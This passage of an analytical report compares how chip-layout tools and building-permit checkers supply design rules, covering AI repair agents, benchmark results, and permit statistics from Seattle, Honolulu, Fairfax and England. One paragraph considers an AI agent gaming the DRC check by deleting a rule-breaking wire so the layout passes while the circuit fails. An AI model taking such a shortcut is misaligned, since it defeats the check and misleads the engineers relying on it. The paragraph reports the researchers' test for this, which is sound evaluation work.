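If the developer freezes the designer's weights, the designer can learn from verdicts only within a session. Treutlein and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 learned less from examples in its prompt than from fine-tuning, but they didn't let it reason in writing first. In *MatheMagic* (2025), models had to infer altered rules of arithmetic from examples in the prompt. GPT-5 improved steadily up to about 32 examples, while the smallest models tested learned nothing. Freezing the weights therefore does less to keep a designer from learning the rules as models get better at reasoning. The drawback of freezing them is that the designer's acceptance rate never improves from one session to the next.

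**A separate repair module.** The developer freezes the designer and trains a second, smaller network on the rejections to correct illegal designs. SHIM, the small model that Özgü and colleagues trained to predict legality, divides the work in a similar way. The module will learn the limits, but it needs no general abilities and is easier to replace when the rules change. The developer has to train and maintain a module for each set of rules and must never show the repaired designs to the designer, which could learn the limits from them. A small repair can't fix some designs, such as one with a stairwell too short for any legal straight stair.

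With periodic resets, the developer restores the designer to a saved state after a fixed number of verdicts, as Drexler suggested doing after each task. The number has to be small, because a designer that already has one legal stair can find the rise limit with about eight well-chosen submissions. The safest version resets after every verdict, so the designer remembers none of them. At an acceptance rate of 9%, it would need about 11,000 attempts to produce a thousand accepted stairs. A designer that remembered might need a few dozen attempts to learn the limits and about one per stair after that.

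Those 10,000 extra attempts add about 17 minutes of checking in total if a program does each check in a tenth of a second, but about 30 weeks for each stair if an office takes three weeks per check.

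## How design-rule checking is used in chip layout

Chip firms generally don't let a designer work without the rules, although they could do so more easily than firms in most fields because an automatic checker can test a layout in seconds to hours. Nearly all the programs that draw the wires have some version of the rules, and the checker catches the violations that version misses.

### From one length to thousands of rules

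In 1980, a designer could memorise the design rules. The textbook *Introduction to VLSI Systems*, by Carver Mead and Lynn Conway, expressed them as multiples of a single length, λ (lambda). A metal wire, for example, had to be at least 3λ wide and 3λ away from the next one. When a factory could print finer details, designers could keep their drawing and reduce λ. Scaling everything by one length wasted some area, because a chip's features don't all shrink at the same rate.

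Many chip designers found design-rule violations only by running a separate program on a finished layout. Magic, a layout editor that John Ousterhout's group at Berkeley built in the early 1980s, checked the rules continuously. After each edit it rechecked only the area that had changed, so designers saw violations while they were still working on that area.

Today's layouts must satisfy thousands of rules, too many for anyone to memorise. According to *Rule2DRC* (Kim, Byun and colleagues, 2026), the rules become substantially more numerous and complex at 7 nm and below. The required spacing between two wires can depend on their widths and on how far they run side by side (*CleanRoute*).

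Research processes are simpler than commercial ones. *Bridging the Last Mile of Circuit Design* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) started from 168 rules for ASAP7, an imitation 7 nm process that no factory runs. Most of the AI results below come from ASAP7, so they probably understate the difficulty of a real process.

### Who has the rules at each step

A layout passes through several tools on its way to the factory, and they have the rules in different forms:

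| Step | Where the rules are | How complete they are |
|---|---|---|
| The factory publishes its rules | A manual in prose, and a rule deck that a checking program can run | Complete |
| A program places the cells and routes the wires | A technology file | Simplified |
| An engineer edits the layout | The editor, or a checker that the editor calls | Simplified or complete |
| The team checks unfinished work | A selection from the rule deck | About half |
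| The team runs the sign-off check | The rule deck | Complete |
| Someone waives a violation | A list of accepted violations | Exceptions only |

A routing program, or router, gets the design rules before it draws anything. *DATC RDF* (2018), which describes an open-source chip design flow, gives the example of a 2018 contest for detailed routers, which draw the exact wires. The contest was the first of its kind to include practical design rules. The organisers put the rules in the same standard files that described the chip, so entrants did not have to discover spacing limits by having layouts rejected.

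Routers can check spacing while they draw each wire, but they may not be able to check a shape's minimum area until the shape is complete. Masks have the same limitation. According to *CleanRoute*, the open-source router TritonRoute responds to violations by increasing the penalty for routing wires where violations occur. Its successor has a built-in rule checker for complete shapes.

*EvoDRC* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, 2026) explains that routers check a simplified model of the rules because running the full sign-off deck would be too slow. Routers for analog circuits simplify even more, typically reducing a rule to one value per layer or leaving it out. If the required spacing depends on wire width, a single value either allows violations near wide wires or wastes space everywhere else.

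### Violations left after routing

Liu and colleagues measured how many violations remain when a rule-aware program has finished. They took five designs through a complete layout flow, ran the automatic repair function of Innovus, a commercial layout program, and then ran the sign-off check:

| Design | Violations before repair | Violations after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic unit (gcd) | 34 | 22 |
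| Encryption (aes) | 972 | 760 |
| Small processor (ibex) | 1,551 | 796 |
| Image compression (jpeg) | 4,481 | 1,815 |
| Processor (riscv) | 9,395 | 2,750 |

Automatic repair removed 63% of the violations, but none of the five designs passed. Results may be better for commercial processes, whose technology files have probably been tuned more than ASAP7's. Still, a designer that has the rules can have nearly all of its complete layouts rejected, so engineers keep the layout and repair the faulty places.

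A few kinds of fault account for most of the violations in *EvoDRC*'s seven test layouts. The layouts have only 47 to 574 cells each but 1,628 violations in total. Of these, 44% break two rules that require a via, a vertical connection between layers, to be exactly as wide as the metal it joins. Two more rules, which judging by their names require the same on higher layers, bring the share to 73%. A router places copies of the same ready-made via all over a layout, so one badly shaped via can cause hundreds of violations. The number of violations is therefore a poor guide to how many separate mistakes the designer has made.

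Repairs take time because each one can cause new violations. Wu and colleagues cite industry reports of repair and checking cycles that last several days or weeks.

### Checks before sign-off

In Liu and colleagues' tests, the sign-off check took between 10 seconds and 3 hours for designs with roughly 300 to 95,000 cells. At three hours per check, the 13 attempts needed when p is 0.077 would take 39 hours, and 152 attempts would take 19 days. A complete modern chip is far larger than any of these designs.

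Engineers therefore check unfinished layouts against part of the rule deck. Siemens' fact sheet *Calibre nmDRC Recon* states that the product runs about half of the checks, finishes up to 14 times faster than a full check, and reports 30% fewer violations. At best, then, running half of the checks finds about 70% of the violations in about 7% of the time. These are the vendor's own figures, but they suggest that a few slow checks take up most of the running time.

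Siemens' *Speeding up early design rule checking with Calibre nmDRC Recon* explains that the early check mostly leaves out rules that depend on distant or unfinished parts of the chip until those rules become relevant. This also avoids pointless rejections, because a full check on a half-finished chip reports many errors that the missing parts would resolve.

The early check still uses the factory's own rules, so it avoids the router's problem of relying on a simplified copy. Tech Design Forum's *Siemens pushes DRC to the left* contrasts layout tools that have the rules built in with Calibre RealTime, which lets the editor call the sign-off checker directly and run the factory's full rule deck, so the editor needs no copy of its own. This shows that a designer who doesn't know the rules could work with very quick feedback, although the engineer using the editor normally knows many of them.

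Automatic routers generally work from an approximate copy of the design rules, while the checker uses the authoritative one, but this division isn't technically necessary. Routers use an approximation because they evaluate an enormous number of possible wires, and fully checking each one would take too long. A person makes far fewer edits, so fully checking each edit is more practical.

### Waivers and what the checker misses

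Some layouts go to the factory with known violations that have been accepted individually, each through a decision called a waiver. Memory cells are the usual example, because factories often test a specific cell shape and then allow it to be packed more tightly than the ordinary rules permit. Engineers also waive reported violations for convenience while a design is unfinished. Siemens' *Speed up early design rule exploration & physical verification* recommends this for faster debugging, along with treating an unfinished block as a "gray box" and checking only its edges.

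A waiver is hard to predict from the rules alone because it depends on what someone tested or agreed. A designer trained on verdicts might wrongly apply the waiver to similar shapes.

Passing the check doesn't guarantee a working chip either. In *Securing your silicon*, Khalaf describes how routing and filling tools accidentally add or delete shapes inside a finished block that the designer bought or reused. Most such changes break no design rule, so the checker accepts them. The problem is real, though Khalaf works for Siemens, which sells a tool that compares each block with the original.

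### What AI layout agents receive

Researchers who build AI agents for layout usually give them at least some of the rules, as well as access to the checker:

| System | Rules supplied | Use of the checker |
|---|---|---|
| DAC26 benchmark | Rule deck and information from the manual | Yes |
| EvoDRC | Rule deck by layer, images from the manual, repair advice | Yes, on small regions |
| PostEDA-Bench | Name and short description of each broken rule | Yes, on the whole layout |
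| SGLayout | None among its listed reference material | Receives violation reports |

The first row is PostEDA-Bench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues describe in *Bridging the Last Mile of Circuit Design* and use for their own tests.

*Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys 115 systems, four of which take in a layout and return a corrected or improved one. All four use results from a checker, and three also receive constraints, a category that includes design rules. One of the four, drcAgent, is partly trained on rejections. One of its models generates difficult violations, and another learns to fix them from a commercial checker's reports. The system repaired 76% of violations in the first of three tiers of rules, 60% in the second and 25% in the third.

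Esfandiari, Rego and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs for Analog Circuit Design Continuum (ACDC)*, want to build the rules into the model. In an early experiment, they penalised a small model during training whenever it placed one transistor on top of another. It learned to avoid overlaps about 87% of the time, although its prompt didn't mention them. Real design rules are much harder to follow than a ban on overlaps, so the result gives little evidence about whether the approach would work for rules as detailed as a factory's.

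### When the agent has only violation reports

*SGLayout* (Chen, Pu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a designer who does not know the rules. A language model wrote programs that draw layouts, mostly for chips that guide light. It could look up programming instructions, component descriptions and examples. A checker then tested the layout against rules on width, spacing and enclosure, and other programs tested whether it matched the request.

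About a third of the 112 tasks passed on the first attempt. When the same model received the raw reports and tried again, 51% passed within five rounds. Chen and colleagues' full system reached 77%. It records which line of the program drew each shape, so it can trace a violation to the code that caused it. It also records which repairs have failed.

One task shows why this helps. Two parts in a repeated component were too close together because the program set the gap between them to 0.20. With raw reports, the model didn't identify that setting as the cause. It kept increasing the distance between whole branches of the circuit, which didn't change the gap, and failed all five rounds. The full system found the setting, raised it to 0.80 and passed in the fourth round.

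These pass rates can't isolate the effect of leaving out the deck, because a layout could also fail for not matching the request. The rules were also few and basic, and the examples may have revealed some typical dimensions.

PostEDA-Bench gives agents a little more information. Each task lists the broken rules with a short description and coordinates, and the agent can edit the layout and run the sign-off check again. Researchers deliberately inserted the violations in the first group of tasks, while those in the second were left over from a full layout flow. The best model, Claude Opus 5, fixed every violation in 95% of runs in the first group but only 55% in the second.

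Liu and colleagues break down the results for three of the other models:

| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted: one violation in a simple layout | 94% | 92% | 94% |
| Inserted: 5 to 15 interacting violations | 54% | 62% | 44% |
| Left over: repair takes one edit | 63% | 57% | 58% |
| Left over: repair takes several edits | 6% | 18% | 2% |
| Left over: several violations | 9% | 26% | 9% |

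A short description of the broken rule was enough for almost all of the simplest tasks. The failures were mainly on repairs that needed several coordinated edits. The agents may have known some of the other rules, since the ASAP7 rulebook is public and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it could be in the models' training data. A confidential rulebook would better test how well agents repair a layout without knowing the other rules.

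In another experiment, Gemma retried failed tasks with a written note on what had gone wrong. Its success rate on leftover violations rose from 28% to 45%. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the note, but Gemma also got a second attempt. If each attempt had a 28% chance of success, at least one of two independent attempts would succeed 48% of the time, so the note may have added little.

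An agent could also cheat by deleting a wire that breaks a rule. The layout would pass DRC, but the circuit wouldn't work. Liu and colleagues checked 648 successful repairs by these three models for this and found no broken connections. They found 116 edits that broke the circuit, all in runs that failed DRC. But the agents hadn't been trained on this checker's results, and an agent that had might be more likely to find this shortcut.

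### When the agent has the whole rule deck

EvoDRC shows how hard layout repair remains when an agent has the complete rules. Wu and colleagues divide a layout into small regions and assign an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to each. The agent can test a repair on its region, see which neighbouring shapes the repair touches, and check that every connection is intact. After each round, of which there are up to five, other agents study which repairs worked and rewrite the advice for each layer.

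It removed 73.5% of all violations in the seven layouts, but only two ended up fully legal. Progress was uneven. One layout fell from 244 violations to 145 after the first round, rose to 233, and finished at 109. The total cost was $1,152, or about 96 cents per violation removed.

Wu and colleagues also switched off parts of the system one at a time:

| Version | Average reduction per layout |
|---|---|
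| Complete system | 83.6% |
| No repair advice at the start, only the rule deck | 51.0% |
| Advice never updated | 77.9% |
| No division into regions | 73.0% |

The starting advice made the largest difference. It came from one small circuit in which the researchers had removed 37 violations by hand. Without it, the agents removed far fewer violations, even though they had every rule in machine-readable form and could learn from their own repairs. The table seems to be based on one run per version, so the smaller differences could be chance. The largest one suggests that experience of repairing layouts helps a lot, even when the designer has all the rules.

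Dividing the layout into parts helped most with the largest layout, where the complete system removed 490 of 765 violations. A single agent working on the whole layout removed only 81, mainly because it never got to most of them.

None of these experiments tested the same agent on the same layouts with and without the rule deck, so they can't show how much the deck helps. They show only that agents often fail with it and sometimes succeed without it.

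### Agents that write the checker

For every new process, a factory has to turn the written rules in its manual into code that a checker can run. Kim and colleagues tested whether language models could do this work. Each of their 1,000 tasks gives a rule in words, such as a minimum distance of 0.550 µm between two kinds of region. The model writes a script, which counts as correct only if it gives the right result on every test layout for that rule. Many of those layouts break the rule by the smallest possible margin.

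The strongest of the three models tested, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, wrote correct scripts for 32.5% of the rules in one attempt. Kim and colleagues then had it write 20 versions of each script. Their program generated new layouts to distinguish versions that had behaved identically so far. Choosing among the versions this way raised the success rate to 63.8%. At least one of the 20 versions was correct for 72.1% of the rules.

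Only about 4% of the chosen scripts crashed, but for roughly a third of the rules, the script ran normally and gave at least one wrong verdict. A checker's wrong verdict is more dangerous than a designer's mistake because no later step catches it before the factory makes the chip.

Stronger models would probably do much better. Liu and colleagues' survey reports that an earlier system, DRC-Coder, made no mistakes on its rules for standard cells, but it was tested on only seven rules and had access to the correct verdicts for its test layouts. For now, these results suggest that preparing the rules still needs expert review. Chip designers mostly avoid that work because the factory has already done it.

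### Where the comparison with public regulation breaks

Chip design rules, like public regulations, are binding, vary from place to place and allow exceptions. But four features make them much easier to handle than public regulations.

Design-rule checks are formal, so the same rule deck gives the same result on the same layout every time. The prose manual can be less clear, and Kim and colleagues had to discard ambiguous rules when they collected 310 design rules from SkyWater's 130 nm process. In practice, the deck determines what an ambiguous rule means. No equivalent deck exists for England's requirement that stairs be safe.

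Most chip design rules limit the width, spacing, overlap or area of a few shapes at a time, so the checker can give coordinates for each violation and an engineer can often fix it by changing only nearby shapes. A building regulation, by contrast, may depend on who will use a room or what a material is made of, which a drawing doesn't always show.

A chip firm can easily run the factory's own rule deck in private, as often as it likes, before it submits a design, so it seldom has to guess what the official result will be. A designer who needs a public official's judgement can't test for it in the same way, even with software that checks the numerical limits.

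The chip manufacturer writes the design rules and wants its customers' designs to pass. It would lose business to competitors if its rules were too hard to use, so it has a strong reason to supply them in a form that design tools can read. A city has less reason to do this, because a builder with a site in Boise can't choose another regulator.

The cost F of preparing the rules is unusually low in chip layout, so the fact that chip firms give them to their tools is only weak evidence that developers in other fields would do the same. The leftover violations are more informative. Routers have precise, machine-readable geometric rules and still break them thousands of times, so a designer with a vaguer building code in its prompt will probably have designs rejected too.

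## How building-code checking is used in practice

Building designers usually know much of the code before they start, but public offices still send back a large share of their plans. Automated checkers cover some of the rules and mostly run before the official review. An official still makes the decision.

### From a clause to a verdict

Madireddy, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-Driven Code Compliance Checking in Building Information Modeling*, divide automated checking into four steps. For Boise's limit on riser height, they would look like this:

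1. **Rule interpretation:** Somebody translates the sentence in the code into a test that a computer can run, such as "every riser of every stair is at most 7¾ inches high".
2. **Model preparation:** The program has to find the stairs and their dimensions. This is easiest with building information modelling (BIM), where each stair is an object with properties such as a riser height. If the architect drew the stair as a stack of slabs, or left the height blank, somebody has to correct the model first.
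3. **Rule execution:** The program compares each riser with the limit.
4. **Reporting:** The program lists the stairs that failed, ideally with identification numbers so that the architect can find them.

The third step is trivial for a rule like this one, and most of the difficulty is in the first two. Madireddy and colleagues describe model preparation as slow manual work that introduces errors. Early BIM checkers also had the rules written into their software, so a programmer had to update it whenever the building code changed.

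### Clauses that resist formalisation

A person often has to encode performance-based rules, such as England's requirement that stairs be safe, according to work cited in *Automatic Building Code Review* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025). Other clauses are precise but complicated, with nested conditions, exceptions and references to other sections.

Software can misapply even a simple numerical threshold. The American energy standard for commercial buildings, ASHRAE 90.1, has two editions that use different units. One sets a threshold at 25,000 square feet and the other at 2,300 square metres, which is slightly less. A building of 2,310 square metres is therefore below the first threshold but above the second. Wan and colleagues' software converts units directly, so it can get such cases wrong.

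Officials also make exceptions that nobody has written down. City of Seattle's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report*, which covers a test of an AI checker called CivCheck, describes four applications that the software flagged for lacking a survey of the ground. The city normally requires one on steep sites, but its staff had waived the requirement. In one case, all the work was inside an existing basement, and the city's geotechnical team confirmed that the slope outside didn't matter. A programmer could add that exception to the checker only after someone had identified it.

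### Language models as interpreters

Madireddy and colleagues used language models for the first step. They gave eight AI systems a rule in words and asked for a script to check it in Revit, a widely used BIM program. When a script crashed, the model received the error message and tried again.

The success rate is one divided by the number of attempts needed to get a script that runs. Averaged over five rules, Grok scored 77%, DeepSeek 33%, Claude Sonnet 3.5 24% and ChatGPT 4.0 13%. Llama 3.1 and Microsoft Copilot never produced a working script. These systems are now old, and current ones would probably do far better at writing scripts that run.

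Some of the DRC scripts ran but gave wrong verdicts, which the success rate doesn't measure. One rule requires a required exit to be at least 36 inches wide, but the script checked all 14 doors in the house and reported nine as violations. Two of those were less than 16 inches wide, so they were presumably cupboard doors. Another rule requires one room of at least 120 square feet and allows most other rooms to be as small as 70, but the script seems to have flagged every room below 120.

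Wan and colleagues, most of whom work at a US national laboratory, limit the language model to operating COMcheck, an existing US Department of Energy program that tests commercial and high-rise residential buildings against energy codes. The model reads the user's question, fills in COMcheck's inputs and passes on the result. When they asked how much lighting power the standard allows a 500-square-metre bank, the model identified the building type, converted the area and returned COMcheck's answer of 3,019 watts.

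They compared this with having the model look up passages of the standard and reason from the text. They prefer calling COMcheck because the same inputs always give the same verdict, and keep the text method for rules that COMcheck doesn't cover. Their evidence is mainly worked examples, which show that the method is feasible but not how often it is right.

COMcheck is the closest equivalent in building-code checking to a chip factory's rule deck, because a public body maintains it and designers can run it themselves. It covers only energy rules, which consist largely of calculations.

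### Commercial checkers and Singapore's portal

Architects can use code-checking software while they are still drawing. Madireddy and colleagues list several tools that run inside Revit or import its models. UpCodes AI flags problems with stairs, doors and ramps and links each one to the relevant section of the code. SMARTreview tests a model against the International Building Code, and some city permitting departments accept its reports. Solibri checks accessibility and escape routes, among other things, and Autodesk's free Model Checker lets users write their own rules. Many of these tools are limited to fixed rules for one code, which makes them hard to adapt to a city's amendments.

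Singapore has tried to build checking into the official submission system. Its original system for electronic submissions, CORENET, was an early setting for automated code checking in the 2000s. The replacement, CORENET X, requires new projects to submit BIM models in a standard format, and includes a Model Checker that project teams can run before they submit. CORENET X's *Model Checker* describes three kinds of check:

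| Check | What it looks for | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| File format | Whether the software can read the model | Corrupted file |
| Quality | Whether the model contains the information that officials need | Missing mandatory property |
| Regulatory compliance | Whether the design meets selected rules | Too little headroom |

According to CORENET X's undated *About Submission Portal*, the Model Checker covers only quality so far, and regulatory checks will follow gradually. An official circular had already deferred the automated checker to later phases, at a time when CORENET X was due to become compulsory for new projects in April 2025.

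Singapore's Building and Construction Authority (BCA) also postponed the CORENET X deadline to October 2026 for all new projects, in its *Circular for updates to CORENET X implementation plan*. It later decided to exempt smaller projects. BCA's *New study shows cost and manpower savings from Design for Maintainability measures* explains that small firms have few staff to spare and that the costs of compulsory use may outweigh the benefits for them. Preparing a building design in a form that a computer can check is expensive regardless of who holds the rules.

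### Checks before submission in Los Angeles and Honolulu

Los Angeles offers a pre-check of building plans to people rebuilding after the January 2025 fires. When LA County (2025) launched it that July, it was open to owners of burned single-family homes in two communities. The City of Los Angeles offers a version for Pacific Palisades, where homeowners, architects and builders can test their plans before formally applying. Using the city's version is voluntary, according to City of Los Angeles' *City Launches Beta Testing of AI Tool to Further Expedite Palisades Rebuilding*.

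The applicant uploads drawings as a PDF, and Archistar's software returns a report on each clause. The applicant can revise and re-upload the plans, then attach the final report to the permit application. The county warns that a report may take up to ten business days, which is much slower than the feedback a chip designer gets.

The tool covers zoning and part of the building code, including room sizes, smoke alarms, stairways and attic ventilation. LA County's *Rebuilding Together Using AI-Assisted Plan Check* (2026) lists what the tool can't check, including structural plans and calculations, energy documents, and mechanical, electrical and plumbing plans. County staff still review the application.

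The same presentation includes Archistar's claim that a pre-check cuts the number of technical reviews from three or more to one. LA County's public figures, which appear on a dashboard, count registered users and submitted plans. They don't show whether plans that went through the tool needed fewer corrections, so they can't be used to test the claim.

After the fires, local governments issued permits three times faster than in the previous five years, according to a state figure reported in CalMatters' *After devastating fires, L.A. made one part of rebuilding easy* (2026). This is little evidence that the AI tool works, because officials also relaxed the rules. They sped up approval for homes similar to the ones that burned, and the state waived some building code requirements. Fox-Sowell reported for StateScoop that the city also planned a pilot in which some rebuilt homes would skip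 plan review, although inspectors would still visit the finished buildings.

Honolulu has gone further and made a pre-check compulsory. Since September 2026, it has rejected applications for most residential projects unless they have first been through CivCheck, the tool that Seattle tested. The Honolulu Department of Planning and Permitting's *DPP to require CivCheck for eligible residential projects beginning Sept. 1* (2026) also states that passing the pre-check doesn't guarantee a permit or replace the official review.

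Before the requirement took effect, the department published a comparison of applications with and without CivCheck in Honolulu Department of Planning and Permitting's *DPP Launches Priority Review to fast-track permits using CivCheck*:

| Average per application | Without CivCheck | With CivCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Review cycles | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Corrections | 23.5 | 7.7 |
| Days in review | 73 | 32.5 |

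These large differences come from only 17 applications without CivCheck and 19 with it. Its use was voluntary at the time, so the applicants who chose it may have been more careful. The City and County of Honolulu published the figures, but its *City earns national AI 50 award for innovative permit review technology* cites a performance report by CivCheck's owner, Clariti, for at least the time saving. Nearly every residential applicant now has to use the tool, so the city could get much better evidence by comparing all its permits from before and after September 2026.

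### Seattle's test

Seattle's evaluation is more informative because the city's own reviewers judged the results. CivCheck uses AI to turn the drawings into structured data, then applies fixed rules to that data. In the first part of the test, it looked for missing or incomplete documents in 29 applications that city staff had already screened. The staff had recorded 90 reasons for sending applications back. The test covered 55 of those reasons, and CivCheck found 48, which is 87% of the 55 and 53% of the 90.

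The second part tested compliance with 67 rules for small residential buildings, including the limits on stair treads and risers. Across 57 applications, CivCheck gave 1,262 verdicts:

| Result | Share of verdicts |
|---|---|
| CivCheck and the reviewer agreed | 91.7% |
| CivCheck passed something that needed correction | 6.4% |
| CivCheck flagged something that the reviewer approved | 1.9% |

An agreement rate of 92% can hide many missed violations, because most checks on a typical plan pass. If reviewers had required corrections in 15% of the checks, for example, the tool would have missed over 40% of those corrections, and a checker that passed everything would have agreed with the reviewers on 85% of the checks.

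There were about 22 verdicts per application, so CivCheck missed an average of 1.4 corrections in each. That is a serious weakness in a checker whose verdicts are final, but it matters much less in a pre-check, because the reviewer doesn't have to ask for the corrections the tool finds and can still catch the rest.

The city estimated how much time this could save. It assumed that applicants would fix everything CivCheck found, and it modelled both the checks used in the test and a broader set that might be possible later:

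| Median calendar days | Actual | Checks used in the test | Broader checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening for completeness | 54.5 | 29 | 8 |
| Plan review | 161 | 146 | 117 |

Plan review improves less because about six teams examine each plan in parallel. A pre-check that helps the zoning team doesn't speed up the permit if another team is still reviewing the plan. Seattle recommended trying the tool with real applicants, but only to check whether applications were complete. It wasn't clear how many of the city's rules a program could check accurately, even for simple houses.

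### What rejection costs designers who know the code

In City of Fairfax's *Permit Review Metrics* (2025), a small city in Virginia reports how many times applicants had to submit their plans. The figures cover permits issued in the 180 days before 10 September 2025:

| Permit | Number issued | Average submissions | Average weeks to issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home alteration | 117 | 1.63 | 2.3 |
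| Home addition | 21 | 2.24 | 8.7 |
| New home | 15 | 3.57 | 59.0 |
| Commercial alteration | 68 | 2.29 | 6.8 |
| New commercial building | 5 | 3.50 | 21.9 |

The samples for new buildings are small, and the 59 weeks for new homes include the wait for a separate approval of the site's grading. The figures also leave out applicants who gave up.

If every submission were an independent attempt with acceptance rate p, the average number of submissions would be 1/p, which implies an acceptance rate of 61% for home alterations and 28% for new homes. But applicants revise the same plans in response to comments, so later submissions should pass more often than first ones, and the true rate for first submissions is probably lower. In August 2026, Sequeira reported in *Some cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting* that a Denver city official put the city's rate for first submissions at about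 37%. In Seattle, more than 20% of first reviews now end in approval, up from 1%, according to the City of Seattle's *Modernizing Seattle's Permitting Process*.

In each extra round for a new commercial building in Fairfax, the applicant takes 3.6 weeks on average to revise the plans and the city takes 2.6 weeks to review them again. The 2.5 extra rounds take about 15 of the 22 weeks. The plans are with the applicant for more than half of the total time, so a faster checker could remove only part of the delay.

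Seattle also published the most common errors in a sample of applications, apparently 12 applications checked for zoning and 18 for the other rules. Three-quarters of the zoning sample had a problem with the limit on how much of the lot a building may cover. In the other sample, 44% broke the rules on smoke alarms and 44% broke the rules on carbon monoxide alarms, while only one application broke the rules on stair treads and risers. The alarm rules are short, public and familiar to any architect, so lack of access to them is very unlikely to explain these errors.

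Many other rejections don't involve a broken rule. Seattle's staff send plans back for missing forms, illegible text or a site plan without a north arrow. A designer with the whole building code in its prompt could still have its plans rejected for these reasons.

### England's high-rise approvals

Experience with England's Building Safety Regulator shows that rejection can be costly and that an approval rate can be misleading. Developers of higher-risk buildings, mainly blocks of flats at least 18 metres or seven storeys tall, can't start construction until the regulator approves the design. This stage, which the industry calls gateway 2, also applies to work on existing blocks, such as replacing unsafe cladding or refitting a flat.

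*Navigating Gateway Two* (2026), by the roofing contractors' trade body NFRC, gives an approval rate of 32% for 3 November 2025 to 24 January 2026, when the Building Safety Regulator made 698 decisions on applications. The November edition of the regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026) reports 403 decisions and an approval rate of 92% for the twelve weeks to 1 November 2026.

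Those two rates almost certainly measure different things. The clearest sign is that two sources report different results for the same 39 decisions, made that winter by the regulator's Innovation Unit, which handles new buildings. NFRC reports that 56% were invalid, 18% rejected and 13% approved. An application is invalid if it lacks basic information, and its design is then not assessed. The January edition of the Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026) leaves out invalid applications and reports that 41% were rejected and 30% approved.

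Both sets of percentages fit the same cases, which must have been 22 invalid applications, seven rejections, five approvals and five that were still unresolved. The approval rate depends on which of them one counts:

| Applications counted | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 39 | 5 | 13% |
| The 17 that were valid | 5 | 29% |
| The 12 that were approved or rejected | 5 | 42% |

The winter total of 698 therefore seems to include invalid applications as decisions. By the summer, the regulator was leaving them out. In its figures for April to June, the Building Safety Regulator (2026) states that the approval rate excludes invalid and withdrawn applications, but it also reports how many there were. This makes it possible to calculate the rate both ways:

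| April to June 2026 | Approved | Rejected | Invalid or withdrawn | Official rate | Rate with all included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New buildings and conversions | 33 | 4 | 17 | 89% | 61% |
| External repairs, such as cladding | 72 | 13 | 12 | 85% | 74% |
| Internal works | 173 | 64 | 299 | 73% | 32% |
| Total | 278 | 81 | 328 | 77% | 40% |

The total of 687 applications is close to the winter's 698, which supports this reading. On the winter's apparent definition, the approval rate had risen only from 32% to about 40% by June. (Some withdrawals may have had nothing to do with the quality of the design.)

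The November release gives no count of invalid or withdrawn applications at gateway 2, so nobody can repeat the calculation from it. If there were as many as in the spring, including them would make the approval rate about 51%. The release does count invalid applications as decisions at gateway 3, the check on finished work. It also gives 32% as the approval rate for external repairs alone in November 2025, so it isn't certain which applications the winter figure covers.

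Even so, the official approval rate rose between the end of June and the start of November, from 77% to 92% overall and from 73% to 91% for internal works, apparently on the same definition. The rate for new buildings rose on any definition, from 13% of the Innovation Unit's winter cases, with invalid ones included, to 61% of all new buildings in the spring. But the winter sample is small and leaves out older applications, which did much better.

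Approval remains slow, with a median wait of 20 weeks for new buildings, 32 for external repairs and 30 for most internal works. In the spring, the median wait for internal works was 25 weeks for a rejection and 28 for an approval, so an applicant who was rejected once and then approved would typically have waited about a year. A designer that needed 13 attempts at 20 weeks each would wait five years.

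### Guidance, staff and procedure

The timing doesn't suggest that the regulator's most recent guidance caused the improvement. The regulator published this guidance, which describes the level of detail it expects and the most common shortfalls, on 22 June 2026. By 28 June, the official approval rate for new buildings was already 89%. If better guidance had caused the improvement, it would suggest that telling applicants what the checker wants is an easy way to prevent rejections.

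The guidance could have contributed to the later rise, but probably only a little. At least half of the approvals for new buildings in the twelve weeks to 1 November had taken 20 weeks or more, so those applicants had submitted their plans by mid-June. The waits for repairs and internal works were longer. Those applicants could have used the guidance only when they answered the regulator's questions. Earlier guidance may have helped, but it already existed in the winter, when 56% of the Innovation Unit's cases were invalid.

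Meanwhile, the regulator had changed a great deal else:

- **Staff:** The number of people working on applications in a given week rose from 296 in early April to 377 in early June, then fell to 335 by the end of the month. Most were outside specialists, such as structural engineers and fire professionals.
- **Teams:** The Innovation Unit put inspectors, engineers and case managers together. The regulator also sent batches of applications to engineering firms for faster assessment.
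- **Contact with applicants:** Staff spent long periods obtaining missing technical details from applicants, which can turn a likely rejection into an approval. A plan to improve the handling of external repairs began in April.

Stricter initial screening could also raise the official approval rate without any change in the designs, because weak applications would count as invalid instead of rejected. The published figures don't separate these effects. Changes in staff and procedure fit the timing better than the June guidance does, and could explain why approvals became more common and somewhat faster.

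The regulator also reports that well-prepared applications move about 50% faster than poorly prepared ones. Preparation may not explain the whole difference, because applicants who prepare well may also have simpler buildings or more experienced advisers.

The 92% figure may not last. Developers rushed to apply before a new levy took effect on 1 October. Applications for higher-risk buildings rose from 17 in July to 64 in September, then fell to six in October. With a median wait of 20 weeks, most of the September applications would not have had a decision by 1 November.

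### Generators with the rules inside

Some programs that generate buildings have public rules built in, mainly zoning limits. TestFit, for example, lets a property developer enter limits on height, density and distance from the street, then generates apartment and parking layouts within them. Zoning suits this approach because many of its rules define a box that the building has to fit inside. Research systems often start from physical conditions instead. Madireddy and colleagues cite one that uses a building's height and the strength of expected earthquakes to arrange the walls that brace it against sideways forces.

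Seattle's list of errors gives a rough idea of how many such a generator could prevent. Of the 53 zoning corrections in the sample, 33 concerned lot coverage, height, floor area or required yards. A program that drew only inside the permitted box would avoid most of these, but not the few where the drawings lacked information. Of the 66 other corrections, 16 concerned smoke and carbon monoxide alarms, which a program could add automatically to the rooms where the code requires them.

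The generator needs facts about the site as well as the rules. Under the fast-track process in Los Angeles, a home that replaces a burned one may have a footprint up to 10% larger than the old building's and be up to 10% taller. A program can apply that rule in a fraction of a second, but somebody first has to find out the old house's footprint and height.

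## Whether the cost pushes developers to supply the rules

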